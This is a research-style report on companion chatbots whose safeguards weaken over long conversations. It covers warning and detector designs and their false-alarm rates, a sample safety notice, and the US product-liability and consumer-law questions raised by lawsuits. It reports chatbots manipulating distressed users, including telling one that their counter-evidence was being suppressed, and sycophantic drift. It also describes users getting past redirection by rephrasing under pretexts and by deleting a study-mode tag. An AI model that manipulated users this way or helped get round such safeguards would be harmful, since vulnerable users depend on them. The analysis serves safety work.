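If a product had shown a notice every 50 messages to the 19 harmed users studied by Moore and colleagues, each would have seen it about 400 times on average. A status reminder is especially likely to lose its effect with repetition, because it gives the same information every time.

There are no trials of repeated warnings in companion chatbots, so the best available evidence is by analogy. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* reports interviews with young adults who had texted crisis lines about suicidal thoughts. They disliked replies that seemed scripted, and one described the conversations as "the same deal every time". Those replies came from human counsellors, and an automated notice would probably become tiresome at least as fast.

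Apps that interrupt people's phone use offer another analogy. Peña-Albert (2026) found that people's behaviour in the app predicted whether they would accept an intervention, but their screen-time goals and regret about scrolling did not. If companion users are similar, asking them at sign-up whether they want reminders would be a poor way to predict who will respond to them. The analogy is limited, though, because scrolling through a feed is very different from talking to a companion one loves.

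### Do people in crisis use the help they are offered?

Chatbots now recommend outside help almost every time a user mentions suicide. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they gave it in the first reply.

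The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the simulated user refused it. The script allowed up to ten refusals and ended when a reply no longer recommended help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version stopped sooner, though the older versions in Anthropic's two lines already averaged close to zero.

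The chatbots that gave up on referrals sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. When the user declined a helpline and asked to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 promised to stay, though it also asked about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but asked about safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, compared with 100% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 2% of all replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

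Nepal and colleagues can't say which approach is better for people, because their study had no human participants. They also used developer APIs without operators' instructions, so the apps may behave differently.

People often don't follow referrals. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a 2023 survey in which only 6% of US adults in serious distress had ever used 988, the national crisis line, for themselves. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, typically because they couldn't get professional help or feared burdening someone. A chatbot that gives such people only a phone number sends them back to the kind of help they were avoiding.

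Explaining crisis services may make people more willing to use them. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reported a trial on Koko, a peer-support app that Morris co-founded. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. It also asked the treatment group how likely they were to use these services, and 21.8% said "very likely". The rest could choose a reason for their reluctance and read a short reply to it.

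Several hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a service, compared with 39.8% of the others. However, nearly 59% of participants did not answer the follow-up. Counting them as non-users lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach on the Dutch helpline's website. Participants had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline. Of those who finished the trial, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline after reading a message tailored to their reason for not contacting it, and 35.7% did so after reading general advice, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet people who read the tailored message said they were more likely to get in touch later. This difference between what people said and what they clicked is a reason for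 caution about the Koko result, which relied on people's reports of what they had done.

Both Dutch groups clicked through to the contact page far more often than usual. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the site's self-test for suicidal thoughts do so. The trial asked everyone why they were reluctant and ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Either feature might have raised the rate, though people who volunteer for a study may also be more willing to click. A chatbot could easily include both features.

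Among Koko users who were unlikely to use the services, 53.1% gave as a reason that they just wanted to chat, and 42.5% that they didn't want anyone to call the police. Koko told the second group that fewer than 1% of calls lead to emergency visits. This is a kind of threshold disclosure, because it tells people how rarely a call leads to an intervention they fear. The trial can't show whether that message helped, since the reasons people explored didn't predict whether they used a service.

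## How could a product show users that a threshold is near?

A product can count down to one of its own triggers, but it can only estimate whether the chatbot's behaviour is about to turn harmful. Most warnings based on that estimate would probably be false alarms. They could still be useful, but the risk of false alarms limits what a product should do when it issues one.

### Labels and timers

The simplest design is a fixed label, such as a line under the text box warning that replies may become less reliable in long conversations. Any operator can add one, even one that uses another company's model, as long as someone has tested that model in long conversations. Because the label uses no information from the conversation, it is the same at turn 1 and turn 400, so it can tell users that a threshold exists but not when it is near.

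A label can also go out of date if the model changes but keeps its name, as GPT-5 did in 2025.

A timed reminder needs only a clock or a message counter. The operator, a phone's operating system or a browser extension can run it. A countdown to the next reminder can show the user precisely how close the threshold is.

Time is an even poorer guide to danger if the clock restarts with each session, because it ignores a heavy user's earlier sessions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* analysed chats donated by Character.AI and Replika users. Among the 63 people whose files had usable timestamps, the median number of sessions was two, but a few heavy users raised the average to 28.

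### How a second model scores a conversation

A warning based on risk needs a detector, which works like a safety filter but reads the whole conversation. The operator can run one because it has the text, but an outside company would need the user or the operator to share it. The detector scores the conversation for risk, and the user sees a message only when the score crosses a cut-off.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a simple version on 30 dialogues written by Claude, each 20 messages long. (A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to a character or performer.) In ten dialogues, the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot. In another ten, the chatbot flattered the user but no such relationship formed. The last ten had neither.

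Claude Opus 4.1 then went through each dialogue one message at a time, along with all earlier messages. At each message, it answered five times whether the user and the chatbot had a parasocial relationship, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers compared three rules for how many of the five answers had to be yes to block the conversation.

| Yeses needed to block | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Flattering dialogues blocked | Other dialogues blocked |
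|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Requiring five yes answers gave a perfect result, but the test included only 20 harmless dialogues. A detector that wrongly blocked 14% of harmless dialogues would still get 20 in a row right about one time in 20. Claude also wrote the dialogues it later judged, and they may be much tidier than real ones. Asking five times reduces random errors, but it probably won't correct a consistent error, such as misreading sarcasm.

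The method also takes a lot of computation. A 20-message dialogue requires 100 evaluations, and the researchers estimate that the method uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot.

Detectors make more mistakes on real conversations. Moore and colleagues ran a detection tool on the logs of 19 harmed users. It gave a reason for each score and quoted the supporting words. Two researchers then checked every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

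Users wrote roughly 180,000 of the messages in those logs, so the 51 mistaken violence flags amount to about 3 in every 10,000 user messages. But more than a third of the violence flags were wrong, because real expressions of violence were also rare. Such expressions are presumably even rarer among ordinary users, so a smaller share of the flags would be right.

Some of the tool's mistakes are easy to understand. It counted a chatbot's plea to "Put the knife down" as discouraging violence against others, when the user seemed to be the one in danger. It also labeled "Roger that, Commander Data" a declaration of friendship. But people disagree too, and three human raters were unanimous on only 60% of the messages the tool had flagged. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to pick out messages for human review, which rules it out as an automatic alarm.

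The detectors in *From Reliance to Overreliance* look better. The researchers built one for each of 14 signs that a user might be relying on a companion too much, such as deferring to its judgement. For 12 of the 14, at least one version met their standard. The detectors would probably do worse in a live product. In the tests, they had access to up to five turns after the one being classified, which a live system wouldn't have, and a fifth of the test messages were true cases, a far higher share than a product would encounter.

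Suppose a detector finds 80% of the true cases in that test, and 80% of its flags are right. It must also wrongly flag 5% of the other messages. If the sign actually appears in one message in 100, only about 14% of its flags will be right.

The researchers had also removed 41 role-play transcripts by hand, because a character's despair may not be the user's own. A product would have to make that distinction automatically, and constantly on Character.AI, where role-play is common.

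### Why most warnings would be false

Rare events cause the same problem for warnings about whole conversations as for filters on single messages. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 conversations turn harmful. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It gives 900 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones, so about 8% of its warnings are right. The general formula is

share of warnings that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

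where p is the share of conversations that turn harmful, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags.

Catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of warnings that are correct from 8% to only 9%. Cutting the false flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share from 8% to 47%. An operator that wants people to believe its warnings should therefore reduce false flags first, even though missed cases attract more attention.

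Real false-flag rates can be far above 1%. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats, after setting each to catch 90% of the risky conversations in a benchmark. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% of the ordinary chats with a cut-off set on one version of the benchmark, and 20% with a cut-off set on another. A second detector flagged none of them, but it had flagged all 120 ordinary chats in an earlier sample, when its cut-off came from a different dataset. An operator therefore can't assume that a cut-off from a published test will work on its own users' chats.

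| Conversations that turn harmful | Harmless ones flagged | Correct warnings per million | False warnings per million | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.6% | 900 | 115,884 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Nobody knows the true rate of harmful turns, and one in 1,000 is only an assumption. The closest real figures are OpenAI's estimates of possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. Attachment isn't the same as harm, but the figures show that how often a flag is right depends on whether the detector judges users or messages. If the detector still caught 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 12% of flags on users would be right, but fewer than 3%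 of flags on messages.

Checking every message also gives the detector more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Mistakes probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but an operator would still need to require several flags or set a much higher cut-off.

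A warning that is right 8% of the time can still be worth giving as a polite message, because the conversations it flags are about 80 times as likely as average to turn harmful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* argues that more intrusive actions should require stronger evidence, and that a detector's score alone should never justify drastic action.

The paper suggests some mild responses. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it could ask what they think before offering advice. If it seems to be becoming their only confidant, it could encourage them to consider other people. These responses would do little damage when the detector is wrong, though they can still disrupt a relationship that the user finds supportive.

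### A meter instead of an alarm

A continuous indicator would show the risk score throughout the conversation, perhaps as a coloured bar. The product would have to update the score at every turn, and could calculate it from the text or the model's internal activity.

*HoloAegis* (2026) describes a cheap way to do this from the text. The system turns the conversation into vectors and keeps two running averages, one that responds quickly to new messages and one that responds slowly. It scales both to length one and calculates

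D = 1 − (fast average · slow average)

D is zero when the two averages point the same way and one when they are at right angles. The system raises an alert when D passes a cut-off. An operator that rents its model could compute D, because the calculation needs only the text. But D measures change, which isn't always harmful. Moving from talk of a bereavement to holiday plans could raise D, while a gradual slide into delusion might not, because the slow average would shift along with the conversation.

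Johnson and Huo propose recalculating their tipping formula at each turn as a live warning, but this requires access to the model's internal vectors.

Drift monitors have done badly in at least one set of tests. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. In a replay of past sessions, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes, barely more than the false-alarm rate. In the dialogues, one measure mostly couldn't meet the 5% target because the conversations that should have stayed stable also deteriorated. The other measures caught at most 11% of drifts within 33 turns.

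One monitor needed so much history that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34. Another method caught nearly all of the larger shifts within about two turns, but the data were artificial. The study was about reasoning, so its detection rates may not apply to companion chatbots. A companion monitor would also need some history before it could recognise a change, and some users will be in trouble before it has enough.

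People will also take a green bar to mean that the conversation is safe. That would be fairly reasonable in the worked example, where about one in 10,000 conversations without a warning turns harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall. But if the detector caught only 7% of harmful conversations, a green bar would mean almost nothing. Some users might try to push the score up. Moore and colleagues' participants used rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot, and a person who believes they are awakening an AI could easily take a red bar as proof that they are succeeding.

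### Notices after the product has acted

A notice that the product has switched models or alerted someone doesn't require a new prediction, because it relies on the operator's record of its own actions, which only the operator has. The user learns what happened and, ideally, why. The notice can be accurate about the action even if the detector was wrong about the user.

Such a notice can still come too late or contain too little information. In Common Sense Media's assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*, more than a dozen new test accounts produced no parental alerts, while older accounts produced four. Before the launch of the teen version, one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another came three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour.

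In one of the two alerts, OpenAI reported detecting a prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". The word "may" is appropriate because the detector could be wrong. But neither alert gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old. OpenAI didn't repeat either alert when the conversations continued. By contrast, when the testers made similar disclosures to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent got a phone call within 15 minutes.

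OpenAI told the testers that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, though some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer. The company has since mentioned the delay on a help page. Without needing a detector, it could also tell parents about the delay when they link the accounts, which is when they are most likely to assume that the protection has begun.

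An alert can also reach the wrong person. One of the invented teenagers in the test, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Telling a teenager before sending an alert would give them a chance to name a safer adult, although it might also make them stop talking.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets adults choose a trusted person in advance. However, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone already in crisis may find it difficult to set up. Offering the feature when people open an account would partly avoid this problem.

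### Forced pauses

A forced pause locks the conversation for a while. It needs either a clock or a detector, and the operator has to enforce it. The user sees a disabled text box, preferably with a countdown, an explanation and a way to reach a person.

Mistakes do the most harm when the product locks users out. With the detector in the worked example, about 92% of the people locked out would have been having harmless conversations. Among the rest, the lock might cut off a suicidal person mid-sentence. A pause based on time at least allows advance notice, so the user can finish what they were saying. A pause based on risk probably needs a human reviewer, and it should keep crisis help available.

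Users can also escape a pause by opening another app. Sometimes they can easily cancel it within the same app, which makes it only a reminder. ChatGPT's Study Hours, for example, let parents choose when new chats start in a tutoring mode. Common Sense Media found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting the "@study" at the start of a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment the testers tried.

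### Users who steer around a trigger

A user who knows that certain words bring up a helpline or a human reviewer can choose other words, and people already have many euphemisms for suicide.

Keeping triggers secret gives only limited protection, because a determined user can discover one by setting it off and then rephrase the request, without needing a published list. In Common Sense Media's test, another fictional teenager asked about self-harm, was redirected, and asked again under the pretext of a school project and then of cooking.

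A reasonable compromise is for the company to publish which kinds of risk lead it to act, what it does and how often it acts by mistake, while keeping the exact cut-offs and test phrases private. A notice such as "A person may read this chat if you seem to be in immediate danger" helps users decide what to share and is of little use to someone trying to fool the detector. The notice may lead some people to share less, but without it they would be confiding under a false belief about who might read their words.

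### The privacy cost

Unlike labels and timers, a detector has to read the whole conversation, and one that looks for growing dependence has to compare conversations over weeks or months. *From Reliance to Overreliance* warns that this could become surveillance, particularly if the operator keeps the detector's scores as a profile of the user or uses them to increase engagement. A score showing that someone is growing dependent on a product could help a safety team, but the operator could also use it to set subscription prices.

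Companion chats also contain secrets about partners, relatives and friends, who never agreed to any monitoring.

An operator can limit the loss of privacy by keeping the score and deleting the detector's working notes, setting a short expiry date, and barring any other use of the data. It could also run a small detector on the user's device. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used open models run locally to avoid sending the conversations to another company, though presumably on computers more powerful than a phone. But if a human has to check serious cases, that person will have to read what was said.

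### Warnings from a chatbot that has drifted

It is a bad idea to have the chatbot write warnings about its own behaviour, even though that is the easiest way to deliver them. The context that has distorted its other replies will also shape the warnings.

Judging by logs from harmed users, a chatbot could undermine a safety notice. In a long discussion of AI sentience, one user cited articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against it. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A chatbot behaving this way could easily describe a safety notice as more suppression.

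So the notice should come from separate software, use wording the operator wrote in advance, and look different from a chat message. If the user asks the chatbot about the notice, the chatbot may explain it away if it is in the context, or deny that there was one if it isn't. The product could instead send questions about the notice to another model and tell the user that it has done so.

### A sample notice

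Here is a possible notice for a long conversation that a detector has flagged for signs of delusion or dependence. The wording is for an operator that has measured its detector's accuracy and found the same 8% as in the worked example, or about one in 12.

> **This message is from the company that runs this app. Your companion did not write it.**
>
> Our software noticed patterns in this chat that sometimes appear before a conversation becomes harmful. It is often wrong: about 1 in 12 chats that get this message go on to have a serious problem. We can't tell whether yours will.
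>
> In long chats, replies can become too agreeable. Before you act on anything here that affects your health, money or safety, please check it with someone you trust outside this app.
>
> Software scanned this chat. No employee has read it, and we have not contacted anyone.
>
> **Show me what it noticed · Start a new chat without memory · Talk to a person · Keep chatting**

The heading names the sender because users should know whose words they are reading, and a user who trusts the companion may give its words more weight than the company's. The notice then gives the odds as a number, since "may" could mean anything from one in 12 to one in 12,000. An operator that hasn't measured the odds should say so instead of giving a number.

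The advice to check a major medical or financial decision with another person is sensible even if the detector is wrong. The notice doesn't tell users they seem delusional or dependent, because the detector can't diagnose anyone and a person who feels insulted will probably stop reading.

The privacy paragraph is for people who are afraid that someone has already called the police. It has to be true whenever it appears, so the product needs different wording once a reviewer has opened the chat.

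A "Show me what it noticed" option would display the passages that triggered the flag, but not the score or the cut-off. Moore and colleagues' tool similarly returns quotations. The user could then see if the software had misclassified a short story as a confession. Showing the passages would slightly help people who want to avoid the detector.

The operator should test its own model before including the "Start a new chat without memory" button. The button suits a model like GPT-4o, which became riskier with more history, but it would be poor advice for GPT-5.2 Instant, which became safer. Users also get a "Keep chatting" button because a one-in-12 chance doesn't justify taking that choice away.

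This notice would be wrong for someone who has just said they want to die. That person needs an immediate, direct response, and a paragraph about error rates would delay it.

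## Does existing liability and consumer law already require a warning?

US law probably already requires a chatbot company to warn users about a serious danger that it knows of and they don't. The duty comes from product liability, a body of mostly state law under which injured people can sue the makers of dangerous goods. It applies even where no statute mentions chatbots, but it doesn't specify what a warning should contain or when in a conversation a user should see it. A company finds out whether its warning was good enough when someone sues, which in the main chatbot cases has usually been after a death.

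To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the chatbot counts as a product, that its maker knew or should have known of the risk, that the maker gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. Plaintiffs usually bring the claim in two forms, strict liability and negligence. Strict liability doesn't require them to show that the company was careless, but in California and most other states they still have to show that experts knew of the risk or could have discovered it at the time. Negligence requires them to show that a reasonable company would have given a warning.

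### What the families allege

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had used the app for ten months, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to her complaint, he became addicted to it, withdrew from other people and died by suicide moments after one of the characters urged him to "come home". His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

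In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including failure to warn. The company had asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the court did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

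Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they claim strict liability on the grounds that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege failure to warn. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

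Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November. Four concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Jacob Irwin (30), Hannah Madden (32) and Allan Brooks (48) say that ChatGPT caused them to have delusions, and Irwin and Madden say it also caused suicidal thoughts. All seven suits, like the Raines' suit, blame GPT-4o and allege that OpenAI failed to warn. They also object to the model's persistent memory, its sycophancy and the way it prolonged conversations. The objection to prolonged conversations matters most here because OpenAI had already admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

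In February 2026, the San Francisco County Superior Court ordered that one judge handle these eight suits and four others, and paused them until that judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the arrangement and the Raines opposed it. The court did not address whether any of the allegations are true.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would rule out strict product liability. Some precedent supported this argument, since courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. The Florida court treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it.

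Safeguard degradation doesn't fit neatly on either side of that line. The chatbot's words hurt the user, but they get through because the company released a system whose safety training holds up less well in long conversations, and then allowed long conversations. The court reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a safeguard that weakens.

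One trial court's reading of Florida law doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The ruling cites one California decision that found Facebook more like a service and another that treated particular features of social media platforms like products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes courts extending the feature-by-feature approach to AI. Goldman, a law professor, is more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, where he raises the possibility that early wins like Garcia's will give plaintiffs false hope.

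A plaintiff who loses the product argument may still have a negligence claim. The Florida court held that, on the facts alleged, releasing Character.AI to the public created a foreseeable risk that the company could control, so the company had a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions.

### What did the company know, and when?

If an operator knew its safeguards would fail for some users in long conversations, that should be enough to require a warning. The company can't avoid this duty by showing that nobody could have predicted which message would turn a conversation harmful. Similarly, a drug maker has to list a bad reaction even though it doesn't know which patients will have it.

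The defendant's knowledge must concern the relevant danger. *Lyons v. OpenAI* is a federal suit brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after hundreds of hours with GPT-4o. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the suit because a state court was hearing a case about the mother's death. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he explained that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

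OpenAI's public admission is of limited help to plaintiffs because it came late. OpenAI published it on the day the Raines sued, four months after Adam's death, and the four people in the November suits had also died by then. The post alone can't show what OpenAI knew while they were alive. But because of it, the plaintiffs' lawyers know to look for the tests and internal messages through which OpenAI learned of the problem, and to check their dates.

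Those lawyers could also argue that OpenAI should have known much earlier. In February 2023, Microsoft publicly blamed long sessions for the odd behaviour of Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. A careful developer would presumably have started testing long conversations then. But Microsoft had described repetitive answers and a change of tone. Under Seeborg's reasoning, OpenAI could reply that knowing about those problems is different from knowing that suicide safeguards would fail.

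Anyone harmed after August 2025 should find it much easier to prove that OpenAI knew about the weakness, at least for models that share it. In the experiments with "Lee", however, GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as its conversation history grew. A company whose tests found the same for a new model would have less to warn about. Not running the tests would leave it in a worse position, because the law generally expects a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know.

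### Risks found after release

A maker may have to warn people about a danger it discovers only after selling the product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, supports this duty when four conditions hold: (1) the maker knows, or should know, of a substantial risk; (2) it can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the danger; (3) it can reach them, and they can act on the warning; and (4) the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Not every state accepts the duty in this form.

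A chatbot fits these conditions better than most products do. A carmaker has to trace people who may have bought their cars second-hand years ago. OpenAI can already reach its users directly, and it can tell which ones are in a long session, since it shows some of them a break reminder. Adding a sentence about safety to that reminder would take little effort.

The idea of a sale also fits poorly here because, unlike a toaster, which leaves the factory once, a chatbot runs on the company's computers and the company can change it at any time. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI supplies the product anew with each conversation and would therefore owe a warning based on everything it knew when that conversation began.

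### Would a warning have prevented the harm?

A warning generally has to reach the people at risk and tell them what the danger is. A blog post is a weak way to reach them. ChatGPT's break reminder reaches users but doesn't mention any danger. A jury would usually decide whether a warning was adequate. Even an adequate warning doesn't necessarily excuse a danger that the company could reasonably have designed out.

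The plaintiff then has to show that an adequate warning would have changed what happened, which may be the hardest part of a case about safeguard degradation. Under the Florida rules in Garcia, a plaintiff who didn't read the warning or already knew the risk loses on this point. OpenAI's post could therefore defeat claims by the few users who had read it.

Character Technologies argued that Garcia should have alleged that she habitually read warnings or restricted her son's technology. The court disagreed, finding it enough at that stage for her to allege that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger. This matters in children's cases because a warning to a parent can work even if the child would have ignored it.

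OpenAI can cite its figure of more than 100 referrals to argue that if Adam didn't act on those, he wouldn't have acted on a warning either. But telling someone to seek help doesn't warn them that the chatbot itself may be unreliable. His parents also weren't reading the referrals, so Adam's response doesn't show how they would have responded to a warning.

Studies of warnings won't settle an individual case, since a civil plaintiff has to show that the warning would more likely than not have made the difference. In the Koko trial, reported use of crisis services was 48.9% with the extra prompts and 39.8% without them. If the prompts put nobody off, they changed the behaviour of about 15% of the people who would otherwise not have used one:

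(48.9 − 39.8) / (100 − 39.8) ≈ 0.15

A feature with that effect could be well worth having. But a plaintiff with no other evidence would fall far short of the 50% needed in court, so families have to rely on evidence about the particular person. Some states make this easier by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning, but courts applying California law generally have not.

### Settlements and a bankruptcy

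The Garcia case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five settlements. A settlement isn't an admission of fault, and this one meant that no appeals court reviewed the Florida ruling.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company confirmed the filing and said it was using the court-supervised process to sell itself. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also links the bankruptcy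 to the company's legal troubles.

The company expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December and said it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reported on 30 November that Disney was opening the bidding for a licence to the technology at $20 million.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, and injured people usually have to share whatever remains after secured lenders are repaid. The court can also let a buyer take the assets free of most old claims. However, a buyer that used the technology to launch its own chatbot would owe that chatbot's users a warning, and after these lawsuits it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about the risks.

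### Free speech, platform immunity and misuse

Character Technologies' broadest defence was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. It compared talking to its characters with talking to characters in video games, and the Supreme Court has treated video games as protected expression. The Florida court agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a model express anything.

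*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some merit, since a user can get ideas from a chatbot's answer whether or not anyone intended them. OpenAI is now also using a free-speech defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the opposing argument from a woman who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband.

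The free-speech defence seems weaker against a failure-to-warn claim than against a claim about what the chatbot wrote. A family can accept that every reply was protected speech and still complain that the company didn't warn them of a known fault in its product. Requiring a company to give a warning raises a separate free-speech question.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites immunity for content that somebody else provides, so people generally can't sue Facebook over another user's post. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website about AI lawsuits, makes the usual argument against extending this immunity to chatbots, which is that they write their own replies. That seems right for most of the conduct in these suits, although a company could argue that the user's prompts shape each reply. The Garcia ruling doesn't decide whether Section 230 covers chatbots.

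Even if Section 230 covered a chatbot's replies, a failure-to-warn claim might survive. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court let such a claim proceed against the owner of a networking site for models, which allegedly knew that two men were using the site to find victims. The claim was based on the owner's own failure to warn, not on anything a user had posted. Courts have since read that decision narrowly.

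OpenAI also says that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, citing its terms, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. Misuse is usually a complete defence only when the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, though in many states a user's own fault can reduce the damages. The defence may carry some weight when a person tricks the chatbot into describing suicide methods by claiming to be writing a story. It has little relevance to safeguard degradation, which can affect someone who simply keeps talking. OpenAI plainly foresees that people will keep talking, since its break reminder has a "Keep chatting" button.

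The Florida State shooting also raises the question of whether a chatbot company must warn other people about a dangerous user. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. A company can't give that kind of warning without knowing about the particular user, but it only needs to know its own product to warn users about a weak safeguard.

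In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found for young people in comparable cases against social media companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts make chatbot companies more likely to settle, but they don't establish that a chatbot's replies count as a product defect.

### When is silence deceptive?

A company can violate consumer protection law by staying silent, and at least when a government agency brings the case, it need not prove that a warning would have prevented harm. The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under its long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them.

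The FTC explained when silence is deceptive in a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at a person who opened the tank. It held that merely saying nothing about a rare hazard wasn't deceptive, but that telling a half-truth is, and so is staying silent when the circumstances imply something false. The FTC still found the company's silence unfair under a separate test. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

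By this reasoning, a chatbot company that makes no safety claims and says nothing about long conversations may be acting unfairly, but probably not deceptively. A company that advertises its safeguards runs a greater risk of being found deceptive. OpenAI tells new users of ChatGPT's teen version that the chatbot takes extra care with sensitive topics. If OpenAI knew that this care became less reliable after several hundred messages, the FTC could call the statement a half-truth, and an admission on a blog that teenagers don't read might not cure it. OpenAI could answer that its newer models are more reliable in long conversations, but that claim would have to be checked against its test results.

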